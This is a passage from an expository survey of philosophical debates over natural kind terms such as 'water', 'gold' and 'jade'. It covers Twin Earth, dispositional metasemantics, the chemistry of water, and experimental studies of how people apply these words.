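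Externalists have two main replies. Some say that a book is a composite object with a physical part and an informational part. They must then explain how to count books, for example when a shelf holds three copies of one novel. Liebesman and Magidor, whose view Liu reports, say that 'book' in such a sentence has a single sense, which refers to either a physical book or an informational one depending on the context. They think properties are more versatile than philosophers suppose, so that a physical object can be interesting because of what someone has printed in it. This seems natural for books, but it is less clear that it helps with London, where the difficulty is explaining what the city could be if it can survive losing its buildings and its site.

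Externalists about 'water' don't need to win that argument. 'Bank' has more than one meaning, yet one of them applies only to the edges of rivers. Similarly, if one sense of 'water' depends on underlying structure, Putnam's account may be correct for that sense, and Pietroski accepts that people sometimes use the word this way. But Putnam would have to give up the claim that nobody could correctly call XYZ 'water' in any ordinary sense.

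If Pietroski is right, "What is water?" may have more than one correct answer even when the question is about the stuff and not the word. Liu recommends that philosophers who ask what something is first say which sense of the word they mean. But she also warns against inferring distinctions in nature from distinctions in language. The distinction between 'fruit' and 'vegetable' matters to cooks but does not correspond neatly to any division among plants.

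### Mistakes that everyone makes

The simplest version of the use view is that a word applies to whatever people apply it to. This can't be right, because a whole community can be mistaken. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' time could have distinguished from gold, but that modern chemists easily could. On the simplest version, the Greek word for gold applied to that metal, so the Greeks would have made no mistake in calling it gold.

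The same version makes meanings change too easily. If chemists stopped applying 'gold' to a certain metal, they would be giving the word a new meaning, so they would not be disagreeing with Archimedes if he had called that metal gold. Cohnitz and Haukioja's *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* points out that this problem affects any view on which meanings follow speakers' beliefs or their habits of applying words. People differ in both and often change them, so such a view makes it hard to explain how two people can talk about the same thing, or how a later scientific theory can correct an earlier one.

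A better version of the use view counts what people do when they learn more as part of use. According to legend, Archimedes tested a crown for a king who suspected the goldsmith of mixing silver into it. The crown looked like gold, but the king cared whether it *was* gold. If he was willing to stop calling it gold because of a test he had not yet heard of, his use of the word already allowed for mistakes that nobody at the time could detect. The word could also keep its meaning when beliefs about gold changed, as long as speakers would treat the change as correcting what they had said before.

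### What makes a nature count

Cohnitz and Haukioja have developed this thought into a general account, which they call meta-internalism. They separate two questions that people tend to conflate in arguments about Twin Earth. The first is what determines which liquids 'water' covers, and an externalist answers that the structure of the local liquid does. The second is why structure has this role for 'water' but not for 'bachelor'. Cohnitz and Haukioja answer that this depends on how the speaker is disposed to apply, interpret and correct the word in various circumstances. A person can accept meta-internalism and still be an externalist about 'water'.

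Cohnitz and Haukioja think that most externalists, including Putnam, have always assumed something like this. Putnam thought that if our pencils turned out to be organisms, 'pencil' would refer to things with that nature, because this is what "we intend to refer to". They ask what would follow if he had misdescribed our intention, and we use 'pencil' for anything that writes with a core in a protective casing. We would then have learned something astonishing about pencils, but the word would still refer to things with that function.

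They describe three kinds of readiness to correct oneself.

The first is a readiness to reclassify things after learning more about them. Suppose scientists found that nearly all unmarried men, and a few married women, had a certain neural structure. Nobody would start calling those women bachelors. But suppose one in a thousand of the pieces we call gold turned out to have a different atomic number from the rest, and some greenish metal had the same number as the majority. Cohnitz and Haukioja think we would stop counting the odd pieces as gold and start counting the greenish metal. If speakers are systematically disposed to react this way, the hidden nature of gold helps determine what 'gold' covers.

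The second is a readiness to defer to people who know the word better. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms because they would change their classification if a botanist corrected them. This explains the division of linguistic labour and why it matters that Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction about arthritis.

The third is a readiness to take back a classification on reflection, without new information. Speakers need it for every word, because everyone sometimes misapplies words. Two speakers might each call a married man a bachelor. One takes it back as soon as somebody questions it, so it was a slip. The other knows the man is married and understands the challenge, but still insists he is a bachelor. Cohnitz and Haukioja conclude that the second speaker does not use 'bachelor' with its standard meaning.

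Speakers do not need a theory of reference for any of this. Oscar in 1750 does not have to think that 'water' stands for whatever shares a structure with the liquid in the lakes, as long as he would have stopped calling XYZ 'water' if he had learned how it differed from that liquid. His dispositions may also be conditional, as in Haukioja's ordered list of candidates for what 'water' stands for.

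### Could something outside speakers decide instead?

David Lewis thought that speakers' intentions could not settle what words refer to. Putnam had argued that any complete theory of the world can be true under infinitely many interpretations of its words. Adding "and by 'cat' we mean cats" doesn't rule out the strange interpretations, because that sentence can be reinterpreted too. Lewis concluded that the world must narrow the choice. He thought that some properties, such as mass and charge, are more natural than others, and that words refer to things suitably connected to these properties, whether or not speakers intend them to.

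In *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, Cohnitz and Haukioja reply with a thought experiment about speakers of 'Frenglish', who use every name for whoever fits the description they associate with it. If they learned that Schmidt had proved Gödel's theorem, they would take 'Gödel' to refer to Schmidt. Suppose that some fact outside their heads makes their names refer through causal chains, as in Kripke's account. Much of what they say using 'Gödel' would then be false, but they would still understand one another and make plans together easily. To explain this, we would have to mention Schmidt but could ignore whoever the name supposedly refers to. Cohnitz and Haukioja conclude that reference of that sort would explain nothing about communication.

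Dispositions can help explain why people who look for gold tend to find it, though a defender of Lewis might say that explaining this is a job for reference. A prospector ends up with gold because he throws away the lumps that fail a test, and this is one of the dispositions that Cohnitz and Haukioja have in mind. This strengthens their argument but does not entirely solve Lewis's problem, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and we still need a way to tell which dispositions fix the meaning of a word and which are errors. Kripke drew a puzzle about following rules from Wittgenstein's work on this point. Cohnitz and Haukioja admit that they have not solved it, though they expect dispositions to correct oneself to be part of the solution.

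Other opponents think that facts about the community or the past determine what a speaker's word means, so a speaker who learned a word in the normal way shares the community's meaning even if they would refuse every correction. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue that people can share what they mean without deferring to experts or anyone else, and that the idea that they must defer is left over from descriptivism. The two sides disagree about a patient who goes on insisting, whatever his doctor says, that he has arthritis in his thigh. Cohnitz and Haukioja hold that his word has a meaning of its own, while their opponents think he may be misusing the ordinary word.

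Young children are a harder case. Cohnitz and Haukioja take an example from Louis deRosset in which a three-year-old called Ethan has heard only that Peter was an important man who told people about Jesus. Ethan seems to be talking about the apostle, but he may be too young to understand that other people could know better than he does whom the name stands for. Cohnitz and Haukioja leave open whether he lacks the disposition to defer to others. If he does lack it, they say, the name does not work in his speech as it does in an adult's, even if it happens to refer to the same man. A child who calls a leopard a tiger will often accept a correction, so the disposition probably develops well before the child can think about how people use words.

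### What the account concedes, and how to test it

On this account, externalists are right that people can use a word for centuries without knowing what determines its extension. If speakers have the right dispositions, everyone who applied 'gold' to Putnam's piece of metal was wrong. But people who think that meaning is use are right that atomic structure determines what 'gold' covers, if it does, only because of how people are disposed to use the word. Descriptivists are right about words like 'bachelor', where the features that speakers associate with the word determine what it covers.

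The account makes it an empirical question whether what 'water' refers to depends on chemical structure. Cohnitz and Haukioja think that most experiments have not answered it, because they record people's first reactions to a story. When one of them first heard about Twin Earth as a student, he thought that XYZ was water. He soon took this back, and felt that he had made an error rather than changed his mind about how to use the word. An experimenter who recorded only his first answer would have counted it as evidence against Putnam.

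In a better test, researchers would tell people what a liquid is made of, then how experts classify it, and then give them time to reconsider. The researchers would use familiar words and study how people apply those words, not their opinions about reference. Such a test is hard to run. When Haukioja and two colleagues told people in a pilot study that scientists had found the liquid in lakes and rivers to be XYZ, many assumed the scientists had gone insane.

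If people went on calling XYZ 'water' through all these stages, the meaning of 'water' as they use it would not depend on hidden structure. If their answers still varied with the setting, that would support Pietroski's claim that the word is polysemous. Either result would count against externalism about 'water', but Cohnitz and Haukioja could accept both, since they claim only that speakers' dispositions determine how a word refers. Experimenters would also have to distinguish people who correct a mistake from people who adopt a new meaning to fit in. In principle, only the first group would say that their earlier classifications had been wrong.

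To refute the account itself, a critic would need a word that clearly refers to one thing even though its speakers are disposed to apply it to another, or have no settled disposition. Suppose that people stop calling XYZ 'water' if they first hear about its chemistry, but keep calling it 'water' if they first hear that families have drunk it for generations, and that neither group later changes its mind. Their dispositions would then not determine whether XYZ is water. Andow (2016), in *Zebras, Intransigence & Semantic Apocalypse*, argues that a closely related account, on which meaning depends on how people would apply a word if they had complete information, threatens to make the meanings of our words indeterminate. Johnson and Nado, who defend that account, reply in *Actual vs. counterfactual dispositional metasemantics* by appealing to people's actual dispositions.

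Some indeterminacy about whether a word applies does not count against the view, because Waismann gave reasons to expect it in cases that nobody has foreseen. It would be a serious objection if it also arose in ordinary cases, such as whether fool's gold is gold, where people do not doubt that there is a right answer.

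## Whether kinds have a single nature for a word to pick out

Suppose English speakers would stop calling a liquid 'water' if they learned that its structure differed from that of the liquid in lakes. The lake liquid's structure then helps determine what 'water' applies to, provided that all water has that structure and no other liquid does. Many philosophers thought Kripke and Putnam's theory of reference could show that water has such a structure and could not have lacked it. Nathan Salmon argued in *Reference and Essence* (1981) that no theory of reference can show this by itself.

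### Salmon's extra premise

Haukioja (2014), in *On deriving essentialism from the theory of reference*, quotes Salmon's reconstruction of Putnam's argument. Someone points to a glass, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Necessarily, something is a sample of water if and only if it is a sample of the substance that *this* is in fact a sample of.
2. This sample has the chemical structure H2O.
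3. What makes two samples the same substance is that they share a chemical structure.
4. Therefore, necessarily, every sample of water has the chemical structure H2O.

Premise 1 comes from the theory of reference, if we set aside the question of which of its many kinds the sample represents. Premise 2 comes from laboratory research. The conclusion also requires Premise 3, which comes from neither source.

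Someone might point to a car and say that by 'Zephyr' she means any car of the same model. If a mechanic finds that the car has a two-litre engine, it doesn't follow that every Zephyr must have one, because manufacturers often sell one model with a choice of engines. To conclude that, we would also need to know what makes two cars the same model. Similarly, a philosopher who rejects premise 3 can accept everything Putnam says about how 'water' gets its reference and still hold that XYZ would have been water.

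Putnam was open about this premise and said he took sameness of liquid to be a matter of microscopic structure. Salmon argues that it needs separate support. According to Haukioja, most philosophers who accept Putnam's theory of reference agree with Salmon, and most of them are also willing to accept premise 3.

### Where the premise might come from

The American philosopher Alan Sidelle argued in *Necessity, Essence, and Individuation* (1989) that the premise comes from convention. Chemists can find out what the liquid in a glass is made of, but they can't experiment on liquids in merely possible situations. Sidelle thinks we classify those liquids by a rule we have adopted for the word 'water'. The rule is roughly that if the stuff we call 'water' has a deep explanatory feature, nothing in any possible situation counts as water unless it has that feature too. Chemists had to investigate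 to find out that the feature is being H2O. On Sidelle's view, the rule then makes "water is H2O" necessary.

Sidelle thinks convention explains why we treat composition, and not taste, as something water could not have lacked, but he doesn't think people could change what water is made of by adopting another rule. If English speakers had classified liquids by taste, the lakes would still have been full of H2O, but 'water' would have had a different meaning. An opponent can say that composition is more fundamental than taste, whether or not anybody classifies liquids. Sidelle can agree that composition explains more than taste does, but it doesn't follow that a liquid with a different composition could not have been water.

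Sidelle's view requires some statements to be true because of what words mean. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could separate such statements from the rest of our beliefs, but followers of Kripke can't easily use this doubt against Sidelle. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that anyone who accepts Kripke's view that some necessary truths are discovered by investigation is already committed to truths that hold because of meaning.

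Haukioja thinks we can do without Salmon's premise. He begins with a problem about rigidity, which Kripke defined only for terms that stand for a single thing. Suppose we call a general term rigid if it stands for the same property in every possible situation. Then 'creature with a heart' and 'creature with a kidney' are both rigid. But even if exactly the same creatures have hearts and kidneys, this is not a necessary truth. So this sort of rigidity can't explain why "water is H2O" is necessary.

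Haukioja's explanation is that 'water' is *actuality-dependent*, which means that what it covers in imaginary situations depends on features of the things it covers in the actual world. 'Bachelor' is not actuality-dependent, since a discovery about bachelors' brains would not change what it covers. His own derivation runs:

1. Necessarily, something is a sample of water if and only if it has the underlying property that actually causes the observable features of the stuff we call 'water'.
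2. That property is the chemical structure H2O.
3. Therefore, necessarily, every sample of water has the chemical structure H2O.

The first premise, if true, is true because of how speakers are disposed to use 'water'. They need only prefer classifications in which the observable features have some common explanation, not hold a view as specific as Salmon's premise 3. A philosopher can report that speakers have this preference without sharing it.

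This means philosophers no longer have to defend Salmon's premise, but the resulting essences are rather thin. Haukioja says that if nobody can find an independent argument for essences, we should conclude that our practices confer the status of essence on certain properties. Water would have its structure whatever we did, but that structure would count as its essence because of our practices. This is close to Sidelle's view, except that it appeals to dispositions instead of conventions.

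The second premise also requires a single property to be responsible for water's observable features. If several structures were responsible, 'water' would cover them all, according to the order of preference Haukioja attributes to speakers.

### Can Putnam keep his verdict on XYZ?

Putnam later rejected the claim that water is H2O in every possible world. By 1990 he thought it made no sense to ask what it takes to be water in all possible worlds, some of which would have different laws of nature. He said that water has an essence only because we intend the word to exclude any liquid that differs in composition from our examples. But he still held that an Earth scientist who visited Twin Earth should conclude that the liquid there was not water. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that Putnam was no longer entitled to this verdict.

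Putnam cared about composition because it explains why different substances obey different laws. XYZ, however, is supposed to behave just like water. McDowell borrows an argument from the philosopher Erik Curiel, who notes that physicists can deduce water's specific heat, viscosity, electrical resistance and much else from its molecular properties. If a liquid with quite different molecules shared all these features, the quantum theory of chemistry would be wrong. The visitors would then lose their reason for thinking that composition matters, and so their reason for denying that the liquid was water.

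McDowell, like the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, thinks that whether XYZ counts as water would depend on the theory that replaced modern chemistry. There may be no fact now about what people should say.

Hoefer and Martí answer this argument well in *Water has a microstructural essence after all*. They point out that Putnam described XYZ as indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, not in every respect. The visitors must also have discovered that the liquid was XYZ through an experiment in which it behaved differently from water. So it is contradictory to suppose that people know a liquid is XYZ and that it matches water in every test. If XYZ matches water only in most everyday conditions, its discovery might surprise chemists without making them give up the idea that composition explains behaviour.

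Hoefer and Martí also explain why scientists would be right to distinguish the two liquids. Platinum and palladium were once hard to tell apart. Doctors treat cancer with cisplatin, a platinum compound, but no careful doctor would have replaced it with an untested palladium compound just because the metals had behaved alike so far. Scientists expect substances that differ in structure to behave differently sooner or later.

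Another of McDowell's arguments is harder to answer. Putnam said he needed a single notion of 'same substance', but if our interests determine which properties are important, different sciences will have different notions. A physicist who studies flow with the Navier–Stokes equations treats two fluids as the same if they agree in quantities such as viscosity, whatever they are made of. That physicist treats liquid water and steam as different, while a chemist counts them as one substance. In the theory of fundamental particles, it may not even be possible to say which arrangements of particles are water.

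Putnam could reply that people have always been interested in what liquids are made of. But he wanted this to be true even of Aristotle, so that Aristotle's word for water would refer to H2O. McDowell cites the historian G. E. R. Lloyd, who reports that Aristotle was willing to call the liquid that condenses from heated wine 'water', although it contains some alcohol. Aristotle may have been wrong about this liquid, but Lloyd thinks it would be anachronistic to say so, because that assumes Aristotle had our idea of a chemically pure substance.

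### What is in a glass of water

Even within chemistry, "water is H2O" is a simplification. The formula gives the proportions of the elements, which alone do not always identify a substance. Needham (2000), in *What is water?*, gives the example of C2H6O, the formula of both ordinary alcohol and dimethyl ether. This problem doesn't arise for water, because no other compound has its formula.

The more serious difficulty is that the H2O molecules in a glass of water don't all stay intact and separate. Some break up into electrically charged fragments, called ions, which then recombine. Others link through hydrogen bonds into groups that constantly form and dissolve. How much of this happens depends on temperature and pressure. A single H2O molecule also isn't water in the ordinary sense because, as Needham points out, it can't quench thirst and doesn't have a temperature.

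Impurities add to the difficulty, because they affect the mixture of ions and sometimes make it impossible to say what belongs to the water. When sodium hydroxide is dissolved in water, both substances produce hydroxyl ions, and Needham says that nothing determines which of these ions belong to the water.

Needham asks why we treat all these varied structures as one substance, when we might have treated them as a family of related substances. His answer is that chemists identify substances by their large-scale behaviour and then investigate the structure of what they have identified. One of his tests is the phase rule, which the American physicist Willard Gibbs discovered in the nineteenth century. A phase is a uniform part of a system, such as the ice or the vapour in a closed flask. If *c* is the number of substances in a system at equilibrium and *p* is the number of phases, then the number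 of quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently is

*c* − *p* + 2.

Ice, liquid water and water vapour are three phases. If they are one substance, the formula gives 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so they can exist together only at one temperature and one pressure. Experimenters do find all three together only at 0.01 °C and a pressure of 4.58 millimetres of mercury. If there were two independent substances, the formula would give 1, and the three phases could exist together over a range of temperatures. A chemist can therefore establish that ice and steam are the same substance without knowing anything about molecules.

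Needham's other test involves entropy, a quantity that physicists define in terms of heat and temperature. When two different substances mix, entropy increases by a definite amount, which does not shrink as the substances become more alike. When two portions of the same substance mix, entropy does not increase. Mixing ordinary water with heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron, produces the increase, so by this test they are different substances.

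Large-scale tests for whether two samples are the same substance can disagree. Hoefer and Martí discuss two forms of the H2O molecule, orthowater and parawater, which differ in whether the spins of the two hydrogen nuclei point the same way. They are two substances by the entropy test, but all water is one substance by the phase rule. So a chemist who identifies substances by large-scale behaviour still has to choose which behaviour matters.

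In *Water is not H2O*, Michael Weisberg (2006) thinks externalists assume a "coordination principle", on which each ordinary kind matches exactly one scientific kind. But chemists' use of kind words often varies with context, and when they need to avoid ambiguity, they use a complicated set of terms, none of which corresponds to the everyday word 'water'. Since no single chemical kind is the extension of 'water', Weisberg concludes that what water is depends on the context in which somebody uses the word.

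Hoefer and Martí think that water has a microstructural essence despite these complications. They point out that Putnam said water was whatever consists of H2O molecules "or something like that", and that the varied structures of water have a common origin. A bucket of pure parawater left standing for a few hours would turn into the usual mixture of parawater and orthowater. If God made a bucket of separate H2O molecules, these would soon produce the usual ions and shifting groups. At any given temperature and pressure, water settles into a characteristic state. Hoefer and Martí conclude that the essential fact about water is that it consists predominantly of H2O molecules, and that the rest is detail.

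Sören Häggqvist (2022), in *No, water (still) doesn't have a microstructural essence*, replies that the details of how molecules interact explain most of water's behaviour. Hydrogen bonds between molecules explain why water has high melting and boiling points, and the movement of charge through the liquid explains why it conducts electricity. Scientists have not derived the detailed structure of water from the single molecule. Häggqvist also objects that if we count everything going on in a body of water as its "structure", then Borneo has a microstructure too.

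A proposal by the philosopher Robin Hendry avoids some of these objections. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, accepts that "water is H2O" seems false on some readings. On Häggqvist's account, he treats H2O molecules as ingredients. Water forms when they come together and interact, even if many don't survive intact, as eggs don't survive in a cake. Häggqvist grants that this may be true but doubts that it explains much. Hendry (2023), in *Structure, essence and existence in chemistry*, argues for essences in chemistry on broader grounds, since structure is central to how chemists classify, name and explain substances.

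Häggqvist's objection matters if an essence has to explain everything important about a kind, but less so if we only want to know whether something distinguishes water from XYZ. Hendry's condition distinguishes them, since bringing H2O molecules together could not produce XYZ. Chemistry therefore gives no reason to call XYZ water, although it leaves several other questions about the word open.

### Heavy water

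One of these questions is whether heavy water is water. LaPorte's main claim is that scientists generally find that a word for a kind named before modern science was vague, and then make it more exact, rather than discovering the kind's essence.

LaPorte applies this to water by imagining a planet, Deuterium Earth, whose ocean consists of 'dwater', or deuterium oxide. This is heavy water, made with deuterium, the form of hydrogen that has one neutron in its nucleus. LaPorte concludes that chemists did not discover that deuterium oxide is a kind of water. On his view, having the composition H2O was neither necessary nor sufficient for being what earlier speakers called 'water'.

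The story is more realistic than Putnam's, because heavy water exists. It resembles ordinary water, but it is about a tenth denser and will kill a person who drinks nothing else for long enough. Someone in 1900 who came across a lake of it could have called it a strange sort of water or a different liquid. Nothing in that person's use of the word "water" seems to make either answer a mistake. Ordinary samples don't settle the question, because they all contain a little deuterium, which could be part of what people named or an impurity.

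Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, objects to LaPorte's account of words for chemical kinds, and the history of chemistry also provides some evidence against it. After the discovery of isotopes, forms of an element that differ only in their number of neutrons, the international body responsible for chemical names decided in 1923 to classify elements by atomic number. When chemists identified deuterium in 1931, this rule already made it a form of hydrogen, so they did not need a new decision to count deuterium oxide as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Hendry, whose argument Häggqvist reports, goes further and holds that the 1923 rule fitted what earlier chemists had intended by the names of elements, which would mean that 'hydrogen' had always covered deuterium.

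Needham still thinks that isotopes grouped under one name can be different substances, and his entropy test separates them. Häggqvist observes that the two men agree about which substances exist and how they behave, and disagree only about whether to classify heavy water and ordinary water as distinct chemical substances. Further experiments on heavy water are unlikely to settle this disagreement.

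LaPorte therefore seems right about the everyday word, but less clearly right about the chemists' word. Once chemists sorted elements by atomic number, they could discover that something was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. But this way of sorting elements did not require people who cared about drinking and washing to count every such compound as water.

### Jade, topaz and ruby

LaPorte says in *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence* that much of the support for the view that chemists discover essences comes from the Twin Earth story. He thinks the history of jade is a real case of the same sort, but with a different outcome.

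Two minerals count as jade. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam thought people had applied the word to both from the beginning. Levy, in a review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, summarises LaPorte's different account of the Chinese word. Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite. They knew nephrite so well that they recognised the new stone as a different mineral, but after some debate they extended the word to it anyway.

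The dates broadly support LaPorte. The archaeologist Gina Barnes writes that some Burmese jade reached China after its discovery in the thirteenth century, but that commercial imports began only after 1784. So a few Chinese craftsmen may have handled jadeite much earlier than the story suggests, but still long after people began using the word for nephrite.

If Putnam's account applied to 'jade', jadeite would have been to nephrite what XYZ is to water, and calling jadeite 'jade' would have been a mistake. LaPorte thinks that it was not a mistake, and that refusing to call it 'jade' would not have been one either. Earlier use of the word had left open whether it applied to jadeite.

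Levy is not sure that the case refutes Kripke and Putnam. People sometimes call koalas 'bears', but nobody infers that 'bear' no longer names a natural kind. If Chinese speakers continued to distinguish the two minerals whenever the difference mattered, they may have used 'jade' for jadeite just as loosely. This is a fair doubt, but people who know that koalas are not bears will usually say so if asked, whereas mineral experts accept that jadeite is jade. A better reply for Putnam is that the Chinese word never named a mineral. Perhaps it stood for any stone with a certain toughness and polish. In that case jade would not threaten his account of 'water', but to establish this we would need evidence of how people used the word before jadeite arrived, not just their descendants' decision to apply it to jadeite.

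LaPorte also compares 'topaz' with 'ruby'. People originally used 'topaz' only for a yellow stone, but extended it to blue stones when these turned out to have basically the same structure as the yellow ones. They did not extend 'ruby' to stones that have the structure of rubies but are not red. It is hard to believe that jewellers had firmly intended 'topaz' to follow structure and 'ruby' to follow colour before anyone knew about the other stones.

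LaPorte makes the same argument about animals. When zoologists encountered the platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young on milk, they could have decided either to call it a mammal or not to. He thinks they could also have kept counting whales as fish. But they could not have classified whales as rodents, because the facts about whales ruled this out. Scientists discover the facts and find that the old word is vague, and then have to choose among the classifications that fit the facts.

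This does not make every classification a choice, and LaPorte himself accepts a version of the causal theory. Suppose two biologists each collect an organism and name the species it belongs to. They may be unable to describe either species accurately, but research can later show that the names stand for different species. The biologists have said that they are naming a *species*, which leaves much less to decide later than pointing at a stone does.

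The review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this account of how words change convincing, but doubts that words tend to become more exact over time, or that it would be good if they did. For most purposes, people gain nothing by learning to say that birds are dinosaurs.

### Clusters and cross-cutting kinds

Some kinds may have no essence for a word to pick out. Hoefer and Martí, who argue that water has an essence, concede that biological species have no simple genetic essence. Tigers vary genetically, and a mutation doesn't remove an animal from its species.

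The American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are property-cluster kinds, whose members share most of a set of features, though no single feature is required. On his account, such a kind is natural because its features occur together for a reason. Tigers tend to share stripes, diet and build because they interbreed, have common ancestors and face similar conditions. Some of the features may also help maintain others. Boyd called such clusters 'homeostatic', by analogy with how a body keeps its temperature steady. Some philosophers think life is such a kind.

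Boyd's clusters resemble Wittgenstein's family of games, but they have a cause that people can investigate. They also differ from the cluster of descriptions that some philosophers attribute to Searle, because the features belong to the animals, whether or not anyone has them in mind. A zoologist might discover that some features people associate with tigers are not part of the cluster, or that people had mistaken two clusters for one species. So if Boyd is right, a word can still apply to more things, or fewer, than its speakers realise.

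His account makes the answer less definite. When one population is gradually splitting into two species, some animals may have about half the features of each cluster, and further study may not reveal which species they belong to. There will also be no short formula that states the nature of tigers in the way 'H2O' was supposed to state the nature of water. Someone must also decide which causes to count, since common ancestry connects tigers to lions as well as to one another.

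The British philosopher John Dupré goes further. He thinks there are many legitimate ways to classify living things, that these often cut across one another, and that none is the only correct one. In one of his examples, botanists placed onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks and gardeners did not think of them as lilies. Both groupings were based on real similarities. Botanists have since moved onions to a different family, but this hasn't changed how cooks group them.

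If Dupré is right, every sample of a thing may belong to several kinds at once. This is a problem for the idea that a word attaches to *the* kind its samples belong to, because speakers' interests then have to help select one. Putnam accepted a similar role for interests in biology. He said that descent from wolves is part of the essence of dogs from an evolutionary biologist's point of view, but not from a molecular biologist's. McDowell thinks Kripke assumed that two kinds can overlap only if one includes the other, as 'mammal' includes 'tiger'. That would explain why Kripke expected a pile of samples to contain two kinds only if some items belonged to one and some to the other.

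LaPorte tries to keep essences for biological groups by identifying each group's essence with descent from a particular ancestral group. The Notre Dame review objects that this assumes a tree of life whose branches divide and never rejoin. Single-celled organisms, which are the great majority of organisms, often pass genes between branches. The review also finds little of interest in an essence that belongs to a group but puts no limits on what any individual member is like.

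Dupré's view is much less persuasive for gold. A physicist who sorts atoms by their number of neutrons will separate gold-197 from gold-198, and this grouping is as real as the chemist's. But atomic number explains most of what jewellers, miners and chemists want to know about gold, so people with quite different interests have reason to classify it the same way.

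## What experiments show about how people use natural kind words

If the structure of water matters to what 'water' covers only because of how people are disposed to use the word, then we should test how they use it. Putnam relied on his own judgement that XYZ is not water, and expected other people to share it. Psychologists began to test such judgements in the 1990s, and philosophers later joined them. Most people seem to consider what a liquid is made of when judging whether it is water, but many also consider how it looks and what they can do with it. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the meaning of the word.

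### Tea and salt water

In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much of various liquids is H2O. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2020) reports that her participants put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%. Yet people use the word 'water' for salt water and not for tea.

*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses that the estimates Malt collected could test. The strictest is that people call a liquid 'water' only if they think it is pure H2O. A looser one is that they call it 'water' if they think it is more than half H2O. The loosest is that people think the liquids they call 'water' contain more H2O than the liquids they don't. None of the three fits the results. People gave lower estimates on average for the liquids they don't call 'water', but they still put most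 of these at over half H2O, and the estimates for the two groups overlapped a good deal. Malt concluded that whether people call a liquid 'water' depends less on how much H2O it contains than on its place in their everyday lives.

Malt's finding is an experimental version of Chomsky's argument about tea, and neither applies to liquids without any H2O, such as XYZ. The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that coffee *is* water with something in it, and that people call it 'coffee' because it has its own name, which tells the listener more.

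Malt suspected that chemists might answer differently, so Mazzuca and colleagues repeated her work with Italian chemists and laypeople. The chemists gave more weight to composition than the laypeople did when judging sentences about what counts as water. But the researchers conclude that even chemists only partly include H2O in their idea of water. This complicates Putnam's division of linguistic labour, because if ordinary speakers defer to chemists about 'water', they defer to people who do not use the word simply as another name for H2O.

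### Robot cats

A better test of Putnam's view needs something that looks like a member of a kind but lacks the nature of that kind. In *On the Psychological Basis for Rigid Designation*, Braisby, Franks and Hampton gave 37 London students stories about cats, water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. In one story, a vet discovers that your pet cat Tibby is a robot controlled from Mars. In another, scientists discover that all cats, including Tibby, are such robots. The students then marked statements as true or false. One statement was "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal", and another said that she is a robot and not a cat.

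On Kripke and Putnam's account, Tibby is still a cat if all cats have always been robots, but not if she alone is a robot.

When the discovery concerned the whole kind, the students accepted about 90% of the statements saying that the individual still belonged to it. When it concerned only one individual, they accepted about half, although Putnam's theory predicts that they should accept none. Only the second result helps to test his theory against the view that appearance is all that matters. The 90% would be just as high on that view, because a robot that has always passed for a cat looks like a cat.

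In a fifth of the cases about a single individual, students gave the same answer to both "Tibby is a cat" and "Tibby is not a cat", usually in the longer versions just described. Braisby and colleagues suggest that the word had a different content in each statement, so the students were not contradicting themselves. They admit that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

If that were right, people should readily answer "both yes and no" when given the option. In 2009 Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja offered participants this option in a study using an invented word, 'zircaum'. Devitt and Porter report that only 17% chose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". Participants disagreed with one another, but few thought that the word itself supported both answers.

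### Water in one sense and not in another

Tobia and colleagues worded a similar option differently and got a very different result. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read one story. In the water story, astronauts find a planet like Earth, drink from its lakes, and then discover that the liquid consists of single elements rather than a compound. In the gold story, a mining company finds an asteroid metal that matches gold in every observable way but has a different composition. The tiger story is about striped animals in the mountains of Asia that are less closely related to tigers than lions are. Other participants read about things that differed from the familiar kind in both appearance and structure.

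Participants chose one of three answers. They could say that the thing belonged to the kind, that it did not, or that there is a sense in which it is water (or gold, or a tiger) but also a sense in which it is not truly water at all, if you think about what it really means to be water.

| What participants read about | In one sense yes, in another no | It is one | It is not one |
|---|---|---|---|
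| Metal that looks like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Animals that look like tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Liquid that looks like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Metal that does not look like gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Animals that do not look like tigers | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Liquid that does not look like water | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of those who read about the liquid that looks like water gave Putnam's answer, that it isn't water. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two separate tests for whether something belongs to a natural kind, one based on observable features and the other on underlying causes. When the tests give different results, people say that the thing belongs to the kind in one sense but not in another.

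The figures can also be read as more favorable to Putnam. The long answer ends with the statement that the liquid is not truly water, so 79% of this group chose an answer on which it is ultimately not water. For the metal, the figure is 94%. Someone who agrees with Putnam but thinks people may loosely call XYZ 'water' could easily have chosen the long answer.

Tobia and colleagues doubt that participants were only speaking loosely. People in earlier research chose the same wording to describe a woman who looks after her children only to be seen doing it. They said that there is a sense in which she is a mother and a sense in which she is not, but nobody thinks she is a mother only loosely speaking. The phrase can therefore express literal membership, but participants may not have used it that way here. People might also agree that there is a sense in which a plastic duck is a duck, even though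 it is not literally one.

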